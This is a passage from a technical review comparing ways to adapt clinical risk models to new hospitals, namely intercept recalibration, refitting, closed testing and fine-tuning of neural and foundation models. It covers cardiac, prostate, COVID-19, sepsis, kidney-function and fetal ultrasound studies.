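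Recalibration has less of an advantage over refitting when there are more than two outcomes. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, updated a model for early pregnancies that an ultrasound scan cannot locate, which may turn out to be failed, normally placed or ectopic. New intercepts required estimating two numbers, recalibration six, and refitting eight, only two more than recalibration. With three outcomes, recalibration can also change how well the model separates them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend refitting only when the sample is large for every outcome category.

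### A heart-attack score updated on 200 to 10,000 patients

In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (2004), Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues started with a published model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 3,339 patients in the TIMI-II study. They updated it for the 40,830 patients in the GUSTO-I data set, using samples that ranged from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths. They tested every updated model on other patients.

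The simpler updates performed better, and Steyerberg and colleagues concluded that a hospital should revise a model more extensively only if it has a relatively large sample and uses shrinkage, which pulls the refitted coefficients back towards their recalibrated values. Steyerberg's later textbook, *Clinical Prediction Models*, adds that in simulations an updated model could predict worse than the original, for instance by ranking patients less well.

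The textbook gives some idea of what "relatively large" means by following the same TIMI-II model in one region of GUSTO-I, as patients accumulate to a total of 2,188. The evidence for a new intercept became statistically significant at about 170 patients, or about 12 deaths at a mortality of 7%. The evidence for refitting the eight predictors became significant only above 1,500 patients, or about 105 deaths, and the evidence for a new slope never became significant.

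Those figures show when a difference became detectable, but refitting may have started to improve predictions earlier. The textbook reports enough to estimate roughly when. With all 2,188 patients, refitting used seven more parameters than recalibration and improved the fit by 24.6 on the scale of the likelihood-ratio test. Seven useless parameters would improve the fit by about 7 on average, so real differences in the coefficients account for about 17.6. That part grows in proportion to the number of patients. Refitting should predict better for new patients once that part exceeds 7, at about 870 patients or 60 deaths. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from one sample, and anything from about 400 to 3,000 patients would be compatible with it. A hospital with 120 patients is well below that range.

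### Choosing the update with significance tests

A hospital that doesn't know how its patients differ has to choose an update using the same few patients it will use to fit that update. If it tests each of the three updates against the original model and adopts the most extensive one that is significantly better, it can end up with a more extensive update than it needs, for two reasons. Three tests give three chances of a false positive. Refitting also corrects the intercept along with the other coefficients, so a large error in the intercept makes refitting look significantly better even when the other coefficients were fine.

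Vergouwe and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure, a fixed order of tests that keeps the overall rate of false alarms close to the chosen level. Each test is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed outcomes are under two models and allows for the difference in the number of parameters. The refitted model has to beat each simpler one in turn:

1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
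2. Test the refitted model against the original, with $p+1$ degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, keep the original and stop.
3. Test the refitted model against the one with a new intercept, with $p$ degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and stop.
4. Test the refitted model against the one with a new intercept and slope, with $p-1$ degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise adopt the refitted model.

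Vergouwe and colleagues' clearest example is a model with seven predictors that estimates whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. The model was developed on data from 409 men treated at two hospitals, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. They applied it to 278 men diagnosed through a screening programme in Rotterdam, 49% of whom had indolent cancer. The predicted probabilities of indolent cancer were far too low, with a calibration intercept of 2.58, so the true odds were about 13 times the predicted ones. The calibration slope was 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1.

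Each of the three updates was significantly better than the original when tested separately. Refitting also changed the coefficients a lot. One biopsy grade's coefficient went from −0.05 to −1.74, and another's changed sign, from −0.30 to 0.37. The researchers estimated how the refitted model would perform on new men by bootstrapping, which repeats the fitting on resampled patients and measures how far performance drops outside each resample. The corrected calibration slope was 0.86, so the refitted predictions were too extreme. With only the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76.

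In the closed procedure, the refitted model fit far better than the original (a test statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom). It did not fit significantly better than the model with only a new intercept (7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, $p = 0.40$), so the procedure adopted the new intercept. The resulting model had a slope of 1.01 and an AUROC of 0.75, the same AUROC as the refitted model. Estimating eight parameters gave an overconfident model that was worse than the one that estimated only the intercept. But refitting was not harmful adaptation in this case, because the refitted model still improved on the original, whose odds were wrong by a factor of 13.

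A model doesn't always need a new intercept when the outcome is more or less common in the new population. Vergouwe and colleagues also applied a model of death after traumatic brain injury to a European survey of 822 patients. Mortality was 34%, compared with 24% in the patients used to develop the model, but the calibration intercept was −0.01 because the predictors already accounted for the higher risk. The calibration slope was 1.25, so the predictions were too moderate. With all 822 patients, the procedure selected refitting, which raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.85. Refitting on only the first 200 patients gave a corrected slope of 0.82, which means the new predictions were too extreme.

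The procedure can select refitting, the most extensive update, even when the original model is well calibrated. In a third example, a model of serious bacterial infection in children with fever had an intercept of −0.18 and a slope of 0.96 in newer patients from the same hospital, which indicated good calibration. When the researchers drew small update samples, the procedure kept the original model in 65% of them but selected refitting in 30%.

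The researchers simulated patients for whom the original model was exactly right, to measure how often the procedure would change it unnecessarily. With five events per predictor, this happened in 7% or 8% of samples, slightly more than the intended 5%. In prostate samples of 70 men, the average squared error of the coefficients was 8.0 after refitting and 1.0 under the procedure. These simulations were the best case for the procedure, because the original model never needed changing. Shrinking the refitted coefficients reduced their error from 8.0 to 0.4, so much of the error came from refitting without shrinkage.

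With 120 patients, the procedure can also miss a serious error. Suppose the small hospital tests a score with eight predictors, and only its intercept is wrong. The test in step 2 checks the intercept and eight coefficients together, so it has little power to detect an error in just one of them. With 12 deaths, it would detect the error four times out of five only if the true odds of death were at least roughly 3.3 times the predicted odds. A test of the intercept alone would need a factor of about 2.3. A hospital whose patients have twice the predicted odds of dying would therefore often keep the source model unchanged. Wang and Lin's proof that testing first cannot make borrowing safe relies on moderate differences of this kind.

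### Updating every three months

Hospitals also update scores repeatedly, because treatments and patients change over time. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, fitted to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009. Mortality fell from 17.8% in those years to 13.2% in 2010–2015. They updated the model after every quarter of the later period and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or about four deaths for each of the 15 numbers estimated in a refit.

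| Strategy, applied every quarter | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

Refitting the model every quarter worsened its AUROC and calibration slope, and its Brier score was no better than if it had been left alone. The calibration slope was 0.021, far below the ideal of 1, probably because a few predictions were very close to 0 or 1. Such predictions can lower the slope this much while barely affecting the Brier score.

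Recalibration did best, but the underlying model was weak. Giving every patient the period's average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115, only 0.002 worse than the recalibrated models. The AUROCs of about 0.6 also show that the model was poor at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, which recalibration did not improve. Recalibration helped by removing most of the penalty for predicting the previous decade's death rate.

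The closed testing procedure changed the model in 12 of the 24 quarters. It updated only the intercept three times, updated the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times. Those five refits lowered its AUROC to 0.575. Each update started from the previous one, so the coefficients from a bad refit stayed in the model until the next refit replaced them.

Refitting worked much better with more patients. When Schnellinger and colleagues updated only every two years, each refit used about 3,650 patients and 480 deaths. The AUROC after refitting rose to 0.601 and the calibration slope to 0.570. Fitting a new intercept and slope still gave better calibration, with a calibration slope of 0.802. For the heart-attack model, 3,650 patients would probably have been enough to justify refitting. The number needed depends on how much the coefficients have really changed, and in the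 transplant data most of the change seems to have been in the overall risk.

Results for survival models, which predict how long patients go without an event, are similar. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which every updating method improved calibration when mortality was changing. Re-estimating only the baseline risk worked well in smaller samples, while refitting made the estimated effects of predictors jump from one period to the next. In real records, where deaths from COVID-19 were rare, no method was best overall at predicting them.

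### Recalibrating on 100 patients

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, found that 100 patients can be too few to recalibrate a risk score, even though recalibration estimates at most two numbers and so seems a safe default for a small hospital. He registered his analysis plan before running the main simulation, which covered 58 scenarios and 1,000 randomly drawn designs. Because each simulated patient's true risk is known, he could measure calibration error directly, as the average gap between a predicted risk and the true risk of patients with that prediction.

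Ebrahim compared several ways of building a risk model from between 200 and 3,000 patients. One was a penalised logistic regression designed for rare outcomes. Three were tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many simulated tables that predict for a new table by using its rows as context. He used these models without fine-tuning, which a later section covers.

The foundation models' one clear advantage in the smallest samples was that they were less overconfident. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the logistic regression was badly overconfident, with median calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75, while the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 had median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19. The advantage shrank as samples grew, and even 3,000 patients were often too few for any of the methods. At that size and an event rate of 10% or 30%, the logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and another foundation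 model, Mitra-v2, each came close to the truth in average risk, intercept and slope in 63% to 83% of samples. At a 3% event rate, they did so in 35% to 50%.

The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did much worse, largely because of a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, changing that setting alone from 0.9 to 1.0 raised its share of well-calibrated samples from 8–13% to 62–71%.

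Ebrahim then recalibrated the logistic regression and the foundation models on another 100 or 500 patients. For models built from 500 patients, every form of recalibration on 100 patients made calibration worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, fitting a new intercept and slope raised TabPFN-3.5's average error from 1.53 to 3.46 percentage points of risk. Isotonic regression produced the largest errors. It fits a flexible rising curve instead of an intercept and slope, so it has more to estimate.

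Recalibrating on 500 patients left the error of these models the same or slightly lower. It helped most when the original model was poor. For a logistic regression built from 200 patients with a 3% event rate, the error fell from 0.0190 to 0.0084. For most models built from 3,000 patients, recalibrating increased the error by 0.004 to 0.011.

In all these simulations, the patients used for recalibration came from the same population as those used to build the model. There was no difference between hospitals to correct, only the model's own estimation error, so the damage came from sampling noise and was about as large as expected. Among 100 patients with an average risk of 10%, the number of events typically differs from 10 by about three. A new intercept makes the average prediction match the observed event rate, which shifts predicted risks by two or three percentage points. Re-estimating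 the slope adds further error.

The simulated result therefore measures the error that recalibration adds, which a hospital has to weigh against the error it hopes to remove. The formula for sampling error in the previous section shows roughly where the two are equal. With 120 patients and 12 deaths, a new intercept has a standard error of about 0.3 on the log-odds scale, so re-estimating it reduces error, on average, if the source model's odds are wrong by a factor of more than about 1.35. With 500 patients and 50 deaths, that threshold is about 1.16. The prostate model was wrong by a factor of 13, far above both thresholds.

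Ebrahim's real data include two cases in which the event rate differed greatly between the patients used to build the models and those used to test them. In a large stroke trial, 80% of the first group died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% of the second. In a set of sepsis records, mortality was 4.9% in the first group and 19% in the second. Every model's average predicted risk was off by a factor of roughly 3 to 4.5 in the odds, regardless of how many patients it was built on, and the foundation models were no less affected than the logistic regression.

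Recalibrating on 500 local patients reduced the average error from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023 in the stroke data, and from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033 in the sepsis data. Recalibrating on 100 patients reduced it less. Ebrahim labels these results exploratory because he had to depart from his registered plan for the real data. The improvement is so large that this hardly matters for the main conclusion, but the results provide little evidence about populations that differ more subtly. He advises recalibrating on at least 500 local patients when the populations differ or the original sample was small, and leaving the model unchanged when it came from a large sample of the same population.

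He also tested a rule for deciding case by case whether to recalibrate. It first uses the Cox test to check whether the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. If the test rejects the model, the rule recalibrates the intercept and slope on 500 patients. It then applies EDGE, a test that Ebrahim helped to develop, which groups patients by predicted risk and checks for typical patterns of error. If EDGE also rejects the recalibrated model, the rule flags that recalibration was not enough.

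When a model was flagged, the flag was right 86% to 88% of the time. But among models that failed the Cox test and were not flagged after recalibration, only about half were adequately calibrated. The small hospital also could not apply the rule as Ebrahim tested it, because his tests ran on at least 1,000 labelled patients in addition to the 500 used for recalibration.

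## Does fine-tuning on local patient records help when a model moves between hospitals?

A hospital can choose how many of a risk score's few coefficients to re-estimate, whereas fine-tuning a neural network on patient records usually changes many of its thousands or millions of parameters together. Changing many parameters may help because hospitals differ in ways a new intercept may not correct. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* describes a model of acute kidney injury that was taken from one health system to five others. All five had lower overall rates of kidney injury than the first, but three had higher rates of moderate or severe injury.

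In theory, fine-tuning should help most when the source model fits the local patients poorly, and it should lose its advantage over a model trained only on local data as local cases accumulate. Published studies broadly fit that pattern, but few compare fine-tuning with both the original source model and a locally trained model on the same patients.

### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of patients arriving at emergency departments. Their data came from four NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. They used each trust in turn as the target for the models trained at the other three.

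The researchers applied each source model unchanged, with a new threshold for calling a patient positive, and after fine-tuning on local patients. They also trained a network at each trust on that trust's patients alone. The AUROCs for the unmodified and fine-tuned models are averages over the three source models.

| Target trust | COVID-19 cases used for fine-tuning | Unmodified source model | Fine-tuned model | Target-only model |
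|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | about 280 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | about 590 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | about 130 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | about 40 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

Fine-tuning improved on the unmodified models at all four trusts, by 0.007 to 0.020, but did worse than the target-only models at three of them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on a random half of each trust's training data, to imitate a hospital with few records, while the target-only models had all of it. A target-only model trained on the same half might have done worse than the fine-tuned one, so it is unclear whether the results at those three trusts reflect negative transfer.

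Bedfordshire had by far the fewest patients, 705 in its whole training set, and it was the only trust where fine-tuning beat the target-only model. Even the unmodified models beat the target-only model there, as the linear example predicts for small samples. This evidence is weak, though, because the test set had only 29 patients with COVID-19 and the target-only model's AUROC could plausibly lie between 0.83 and 0.98.

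Bedfordshire's model was a poor starting point for the other trusts. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 Birmingham patients, it reached 0.852, below the average of the unmodified models there and well below the 0.893 of the model trained only on Birmingham patients. Fine-tuning apparently did not remove all of the sampling error that came from training the source model on so few patients.

Choosing a new threshold from local data restored about as much sensitivity as retraining the whole network, although it cannot change the AUROC. Yang and colleagues wanted a test that would catch 85% of COVID-19 cases. At Portsmouth, the unmodified models caught 67% on average, the same models with a local threshold caught 79%, and the fine-tuned models caught 80%. At Birmingham, the figures were 71%, 88% and 86%. Lowering a threshold to catch more cases also produces more false alarms.

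Even the "unmodified" models in this study relied on some local data. Yang and colleagues rescaled every input using its average and spread at the target trust, which requires local records but no outcomes. Rescaling removes the difference when one trust's laboratory reports slightly higher values for everyone, but it would also remove a real difference, such as one trust's patients being sicker across the board. A hospital that installed a source model without this step might gain more or less from fine-tuning.

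### From Oxford to Vietnam

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, applied the Oxford model at two infectious-disease hospitals, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. They fine-tuned it on the earliest 20% of each hospital's patients, used another 20% to set a threshold, and tested it on the last 60%. They also trained the target-only networks on the same earliest 20%, so the study includes both baselines and compares them fairly.

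| | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used for fine-tuning | 364 | 322 |
| AUROC, unmodified source model | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| AUROC, target-only model | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned model | 0.707 | 0.650 |

The unmodified model was barely better than chance. In Oxford it had learned to separate COVID-19 patients from everyone who came to an emergency department before the pandemic, including people with injuries. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and those without COVID-19 often had another serious infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which produces similar blood results. The relation between inputs and outcome had therefore changed, and adjusting the threshold or intercept could not have improved how the model ranked patients.

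Fine-tuning improved on the unmodified Oxford model by similar amounts at the two hospitals, 0.130 and 0.135. Training only on local records produced most or all of that gain. In Ho Chi Minh City, the target-only network, which used no British records, gained 0.087 over the Oxford model, about two thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning. In Hanoi, the target-only network gained slightly more than the fine-tuned one, so starting from the Oxford model brought no benefit there.

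Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 for the difference between the fine-tuned and target-only models in Ho Chi Minh City, and 0.458 in Hanoi. They resampled the test patients and counted how often one model beat the other. This does not account for which 364 patients were in the training set or how each network was randomly initialized, so 0.01 overstates the certainty. In Hanoi, the fine-tuned model's confidence interval is half as wide as the target-only model's, which suggests that the two scores may come from different sets of patients. The unmodified model's scores come from all patients at each hospital. On the last 60% of patients, they were slightly lower, at 0.562 and 0.489.

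The model fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City scored 0.653 in Hanoi, as high as the one fine-tuned there. Much of what the network learned from fine-tuning therefore seems to apply to severely ill Vietnamese patients in general rather than to one hospital. However, none of the models would have been much use for ruling out COVID-19, because even after fine-tuning they correctly identified only 33% to 42% of the patients who did not have it.

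### Better ranking and lower accuracy in a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predict it a few hours ahead. The source data came from 6,891 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The target data, including both the training and test sets, came from 453 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, 144 of whom developed sepsis.

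They tested a six-layer neural network and LightGBM, a program that adds up many small decision trees. For the network, they first trained only the last three layers on the Shanghai patients and then fine-tuned all six. These are the results for predictions four hours ahead:

| | Network, AUROC | Network, accuracy | Trees, AUROC | Trees, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified source model | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
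| Target-only model | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The fine-tuned network had a slightly higher AUROC than the target-only one, but its accuracy was six points lower, which is negative transfer on that measure. As with the ovarian tumour model, the two measures can give different results because accuracy depends on a cut-off, here a predicted risk of 50%. Fine-tuning may have left most predictions too high or too low.

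Chen and colleagues don't report the calibration results that would confirm this, but they later raised the cut-off to 70% for live use to reduce false alarms, which would make sense if the predictions were too high. In that case, a new threshold or intercept estimated from the same Shanghai patients would probably have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The gain in AUROC is too small to rely on. Even if all 453 patients had been in the test set, an AUROC of 0.93 would have a standard error of about 0.015, and the table gives no confidence intervals. Chen and colleagues also trained on smaller portions of the Shanghai data and found that fine-tuned models kept their advantage in AUROC at every size. The safest reading is that the Boston data did not harm the ranking and may have helped a little, while most of the improvement over the unmodified model came from the local patients.

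Antibiotic use was among the strongest predictors in these models. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and suspected infection is part of the definition of sepsis, so the models partly predict what staff already suspect. Lasko and colleagues warned that such patterns differ between hospitals. These differences may explain some of the fall in AUROC from about 0.96 in Boston to 0.86 in Shanghai, and why a few hundred local patients were enough to correct it.

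### How the comparison changes with sample size

None of these studies shows how the ranking of the two baselines reverses as the number of local patients grows. Fino, Inker and colleagues (2024) plotted this reversal in *Panel estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR)*, though for a continuous outcome. That outcome, the glomerular filtration rate, is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires following a tracer through the body, so doctors usually estimate it from substances in the blood.

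The data covered eight blood markers and a directly measured filtration rate for 3,554 people in nine studies, from American kidney patients to cancer patients in Brazil. Each study except the smallest served in turn as the target, with the others as the source. Three equations were compared at a range of target sample sizes: the source equation unchanged, a linear regression fitted to the target sample alone, and an adapted equation that starts from a fit to the pooled source studies and uses the target sample to correct it.

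Among older adults in an American study called MESA, the adapted equation was considerably more accurate than the target-only one when the target sample had fewer than 50 people. In a South Asian population from Pakistan, this was true with fewer than 100. With larger samples, adaptation neither helped nor hurt accuracy much, probably because the method gives more weight to the target data as they accumulate.

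In the Brazilian cancer patients and in AASK, a trial of African American kidney patients, adaptation needed a larger target sample before it improved on the unmodified source equation. With a small sample, adapting the equation was better than starting from scratch but no better than leaving the source equation unchanged. Hospital 1 in the invented table at the start showed the same pattern.

Fino and colleagues also report results for a target sample of only 25 people. In that test, they deliberately corrupted one marker in the test patients and discarded the two markers that agreed least with the rest. The adapted equation had a 4% to 9% smaller error than the target-only equation in all eight target populations.

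Local data helped because the coefficients differed between populations. The coefficient of one marker, cystatin C, was −0.37 in one American trial and zero in Pakistan. But the sample sizes do not apply to a hospital that predicts deaths. These are regressions with eight inputs and a continuous outcome, so the crossover for a 30-day mortality model would require far more patients.

### Fine-tuning for one kind of hospital at the expense of another

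With large samples, the choice of patients becomes a bigger risk than noise. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Their network predicted death in hospital within the next two weeks, and they fine-tuned only its last layer.

The model became steadily worse at the academic hospitals as it was fine-tuned on more data from the community hospitals. This is forgetting rather than harmful adaptation, because the academic hospitals were not the target. If a hospital group shares one model, staff at the site where it improved might never notice that it got worse elsewhere.

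Fine-tuning on data from hospitals of the same type improved performance on local patients at six of the seven hospitals. The exception was hospital 2, where the model did best when Subasri and colleagues removed hospital 3 from the training data. Including hospital 3 made the model worse for hospital 2 because their patients were different. The two hospitals differed most in how many patients belonged to a diagnostic group made up largely of people in palliative care, whose deaths the model predicted poorly.

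Subasri and colleagues tested the unmodified model but did not train a model on data from only one hospital, so the study cannot show negative transfer in the strict sense. It also provides little evidence about sampling error at a hospital with 120 cases, because the Toronto sites each had thousands of patients.

### Networks pretrained on millions of records

The models discussed so far learned to predict one outcome at the source hospital. A record foundation model learns from patient records without outcome labels, for example by predicting which diagnosis, drug or test result comes next. A hospital then trains it to predict a particular outcome using its own labelled patients. Most of these models don't predict the outcome before that step, so the unmodified source model can't serve as a baseline, and the only question is whether pretraining beats training from scratch.

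In 2023, *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* gave early evidence that the origin of the pretraining data matters most when labels are few. The task was to predict readmission at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, from doctors' notes. With 1,000 labelled examples, a language model pretrained on NYU notes outperformed one pretrained on notes from the University of Florida, but the difference disappeared with more examples.

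In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a network pretrained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it on data from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They used linear probing, with a logistic regression as the new head, trained on between 2 and 1,024 labelled patients. They predicted eight outcomes, including death, a long stay and several abnormal blood results.

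In these small samples, the pretrained model's AUROC was on average 13% higher than that of boosted trees trained on the same number of local patients. The advantage rose to 19% when Guo and colleagues first continued the pretraining on the target hospital's unlabelled records. With that extra step, the model needed only 128 labelled patients to match trees trained on every labelled patient available.

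With all the local data, the trees still did better on one outcome, predicting a long stay. They reached an AUROC of 0.866 at SickKids, against 0.815 for the Stanford network and 0.839 for that network after continued pretraining. In Boston the figures were 0.831, 0.792 and 0.823. A hospital would have been better off using the trees for this prediction, though this isn't negative transfer, because trees and networks are different algorithms.

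Guo and colleagues also pretrained the same kind of network on SickKids' own records, which keeps the algorithm the same. With all labelled patients, that local network beat the Stanford one on seven of the eight outcomes and tied on the eighth. The Stanford network was clearly better only when they cut the local pretraining records to 1% or less. Continuing the Stanford network's pretraining on local records removed its disadvantage. The Stanford network therefore helps a small hospital, which has few records of any kind.

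The choice of pretraining data also mattered. A network pretrained on the Boston records, whose patients had a median age of 56, did worse than local trees on six of eight outcomes at SickKids, where the median age was 7. The Stanford network did worse than the local trees on three, one of them by only 0.001.

*PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) includes an unmodified model for comparison, a network already trained on MIMIC-IV to predict outcomes such as death. Without fine-tuning, this network had an average AUROC of about 0.65 on three other intensive-care databases. On one of them, the Swiss database HiRID, fine-tuning with 1% of the labelled data (about 300 stays) raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which part of each long record the network used.

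Part of that jump probably reflects the unmodified network's handicap on the HiRID data, which contained only 38 of the 951 kinds of event it had learned from. Jang and colleagues also trained networks from a random start on the full target data, but not on small samples of it. Fine-tuning on 30% of the data beat those networks everywhere except on eICU, a database of 127,549 stays. That is good evidence that pretraining helped with thousands of patients, but there is no such comparison for 300 patients, where it matters most. They quote a logistic regression that reached 0.840 on the full HiRID data, within the range of their own network with 1% of the data, but nobody reports how that regression would do with 300 stays.

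*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) best matches a small hospital's sample size. The researchers pretrained networks of five sizes on insurance claims from 1.6 million patients, then fine-tuned them on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients. The networks predicted new diagnoses of high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, and new prescriptions of two drugs. For each setting, the researchers also trained the same network from random weights on the same patients.

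Pretraining usually helped, but some comparisons with 100 to 1,000 patients showed no gain. Aratake and colleagues note that the benefit was "occasionally insufficient" for certain network sizes, sample sizes or tasks. For every task, the best of the five pretrained networks beat LightGBM on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that suits rare outcomes. A hospital would have to choose a network size without knowing those results, and the best size differed between diagnoses and drugs.

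Half of the patients in each sample of 100 had the outcome, which is more than a random sample would usually contain. Kidney disease occurred in 2.6% of patients, so a hospital would need to look through about 1,900 records to find 50 cases. Training on a balanced sample also inflates the predicted risks. For kidney disease, the predicted odds would be about 37 times too high for ordinary patients unless someone corrected them, and neither of the study's two measures would show the error.

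The Japanese study used patients from the same 32 hospitals for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, so it shows the effect of having few labels but not of changing hospital. Other studies have the same limitation. *SurvivEHR* (2026) pretrained a network on primary-care records from across the country and then fine-tuned it on patients in London. Its concordance index, which extends the AUROC to the timing of events, was 0.835, against 0.813 for the same network trained on London alone. *Pretrained transformer framework on pediatric claims data for population specific tasks* (2022) reports a large gain from pretraining on children's insurance claims, but it tested on a held-out part of the same Ohio data. A hospital in another country would probably see smaller gains.

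### How often does harm appear?

The table gives the results of the main studies. "Better" and "worse" describe the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted model, judged by AUROC unless the table names another measure.

| Study | Labelled local patients | Compared with the unmodified model | Compared with a target-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, NHS trusts | about 350 to 11,000 | better at all four | worse at three of four, with half the data |
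| Yang and colleagues, Vietnam | 322 and 364 | better at both | better at one, similar at the other |
| Chen and colleagues, sepsis | fewer than 453 | better | similar AUROC; accuracy worse for the network |
| Fino and colleagues, kidney function | 25 upwards | smaller error, but only in larger samples for two populations | smaller error in small samples, then similar |
| Subasri and colleagues, Toronto | thousands | better at six of seven | not tested |
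| Guo and colleagues, Stanford network | 2 to 1,024 | does not apply | better than local trees on average |
| Jang and colleagues, intensive care | about 1% of each database upwards | better | not tested at equal size |
| Aratake and colleagues, Japan | 100 to 1,000 | does not apply | usually better |

None of these results is a clear case of fine-tuning making a model worse. Among the yes-or-no outcomes, Hospital 2 in Toronto comes closest, since fine-tuning did not improve results there. But theory predicts harm when the source model already works well and there are few local cases, and hardly any of these studies met both conditions. In Vietnam and on HiRID, the unmodified models were so poor that almost any local training would have improved them. The English source models were good, but three of the four trusts had well over a hundred COVID-19 cases to fine-tune on, compared with a dozen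 deaths at the small hospital.

There is less evidence on negative transfer than the number of studies suggests. Only the Vietnamese and Shanghai studies moved a model to a new hospital, predicted a yes-or-no outcome, and trained the same algorithm on the same local patients with and without the source data. Across their four comparisons, the fine-tuned model ranked patients better than the model trained only on local data three times and slightly worse once. Only the difference in Ho Chi Minh City is large enough to distinguish from chance.

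Outright failures are easier to find in related studies that don't use hospital records. *Assessment of deep learning and transfer learning for cancer prediction* (2022) used gene-expression measurements, which record how active each gene is. The networks learned from thousands of unlabelled samples and then from up to 500 labelled ones. For every type of tissue, the fine-tuned network was no more accurate than the same network trained on the labelled samples alone.

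*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) compared training on Boston's patients with training on NYU's for predicting readmission in the Boston data. Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose language model, scored 2.5 points of AUROC higher after training on NYU's patients, probably because NYU had more labelled patients. A language model already trained on clinical text scored 1.2 points higher with Boston's labels. Neither comparison tested training on NYU first and Boston second, which is what a hospital adapting a finished model would do.

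Selective reporting could hide further failures, since even the published papers give some results little prominence. The abstract of the study of NHS trusts says that transfer learning achieved "the best results" and doesn't mention that target-only models scored higher at three trusts. The loss at Toronto's academic hospitals gets one sentence and a supplementary figure in an article whose main message is that fine-tuning and updating help. Aratake and colleagues report one network size in the main text and the other four in a supplement. The full papers contain all of these results, but someone who reads only abstracts would conclude that fine-tuning nearly always works.

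Researchers also choose where to test, and *Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations* describes its own setting as favourable because the African and Asian sites collected data under a common protocol. It also fine-tuned on risks calculated from a regression fitted to the target population, so its gains are weak evidence of how well fine-tuning on a small sample of real outcomes would work.

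The true rate of harm is probably higher than these papers suggest, because failures can easily go unpublished. Most of the papers present a new model or method, and a team whose fine-tuned model turned out worse would have little to present. Chen and colleagues registered their study only retrospectively, so the registration can't show which comparisons they had planned. A hospital that fine-tunes a model, finds it worse and returns to the original doesn't have to tell anyone. The papers give no basis for estimating how much higher the true rate is.

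## What happens with medical images and recordings when target cases are few?

In the patient-record studies, fine-tuning rarely made a good source model worse. Studies of medical images contain clearer examples of fine-tuning doing harm. Their target samples can be as small as one or two images, because an expert often has to label or trace each image by hand.

### A fetal head model on a handheld probe

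Doctors measure the circumference of a fetus's head on ultrasound to estimate how far a pregnancy has progressed. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, applied a network trained on about 800 hospital scans to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The network segments each image, classifying every pixel as head or background. Software then fits an ellipse to the head region and calculates its circumference.

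The average error was 2.34 mm on new hospital scans and 16.12 mm on the handheld images, for heads averaging 312 mm. The reference was the measurement in the hospital record, which the same sonographer had made on hospital equipment the same day.

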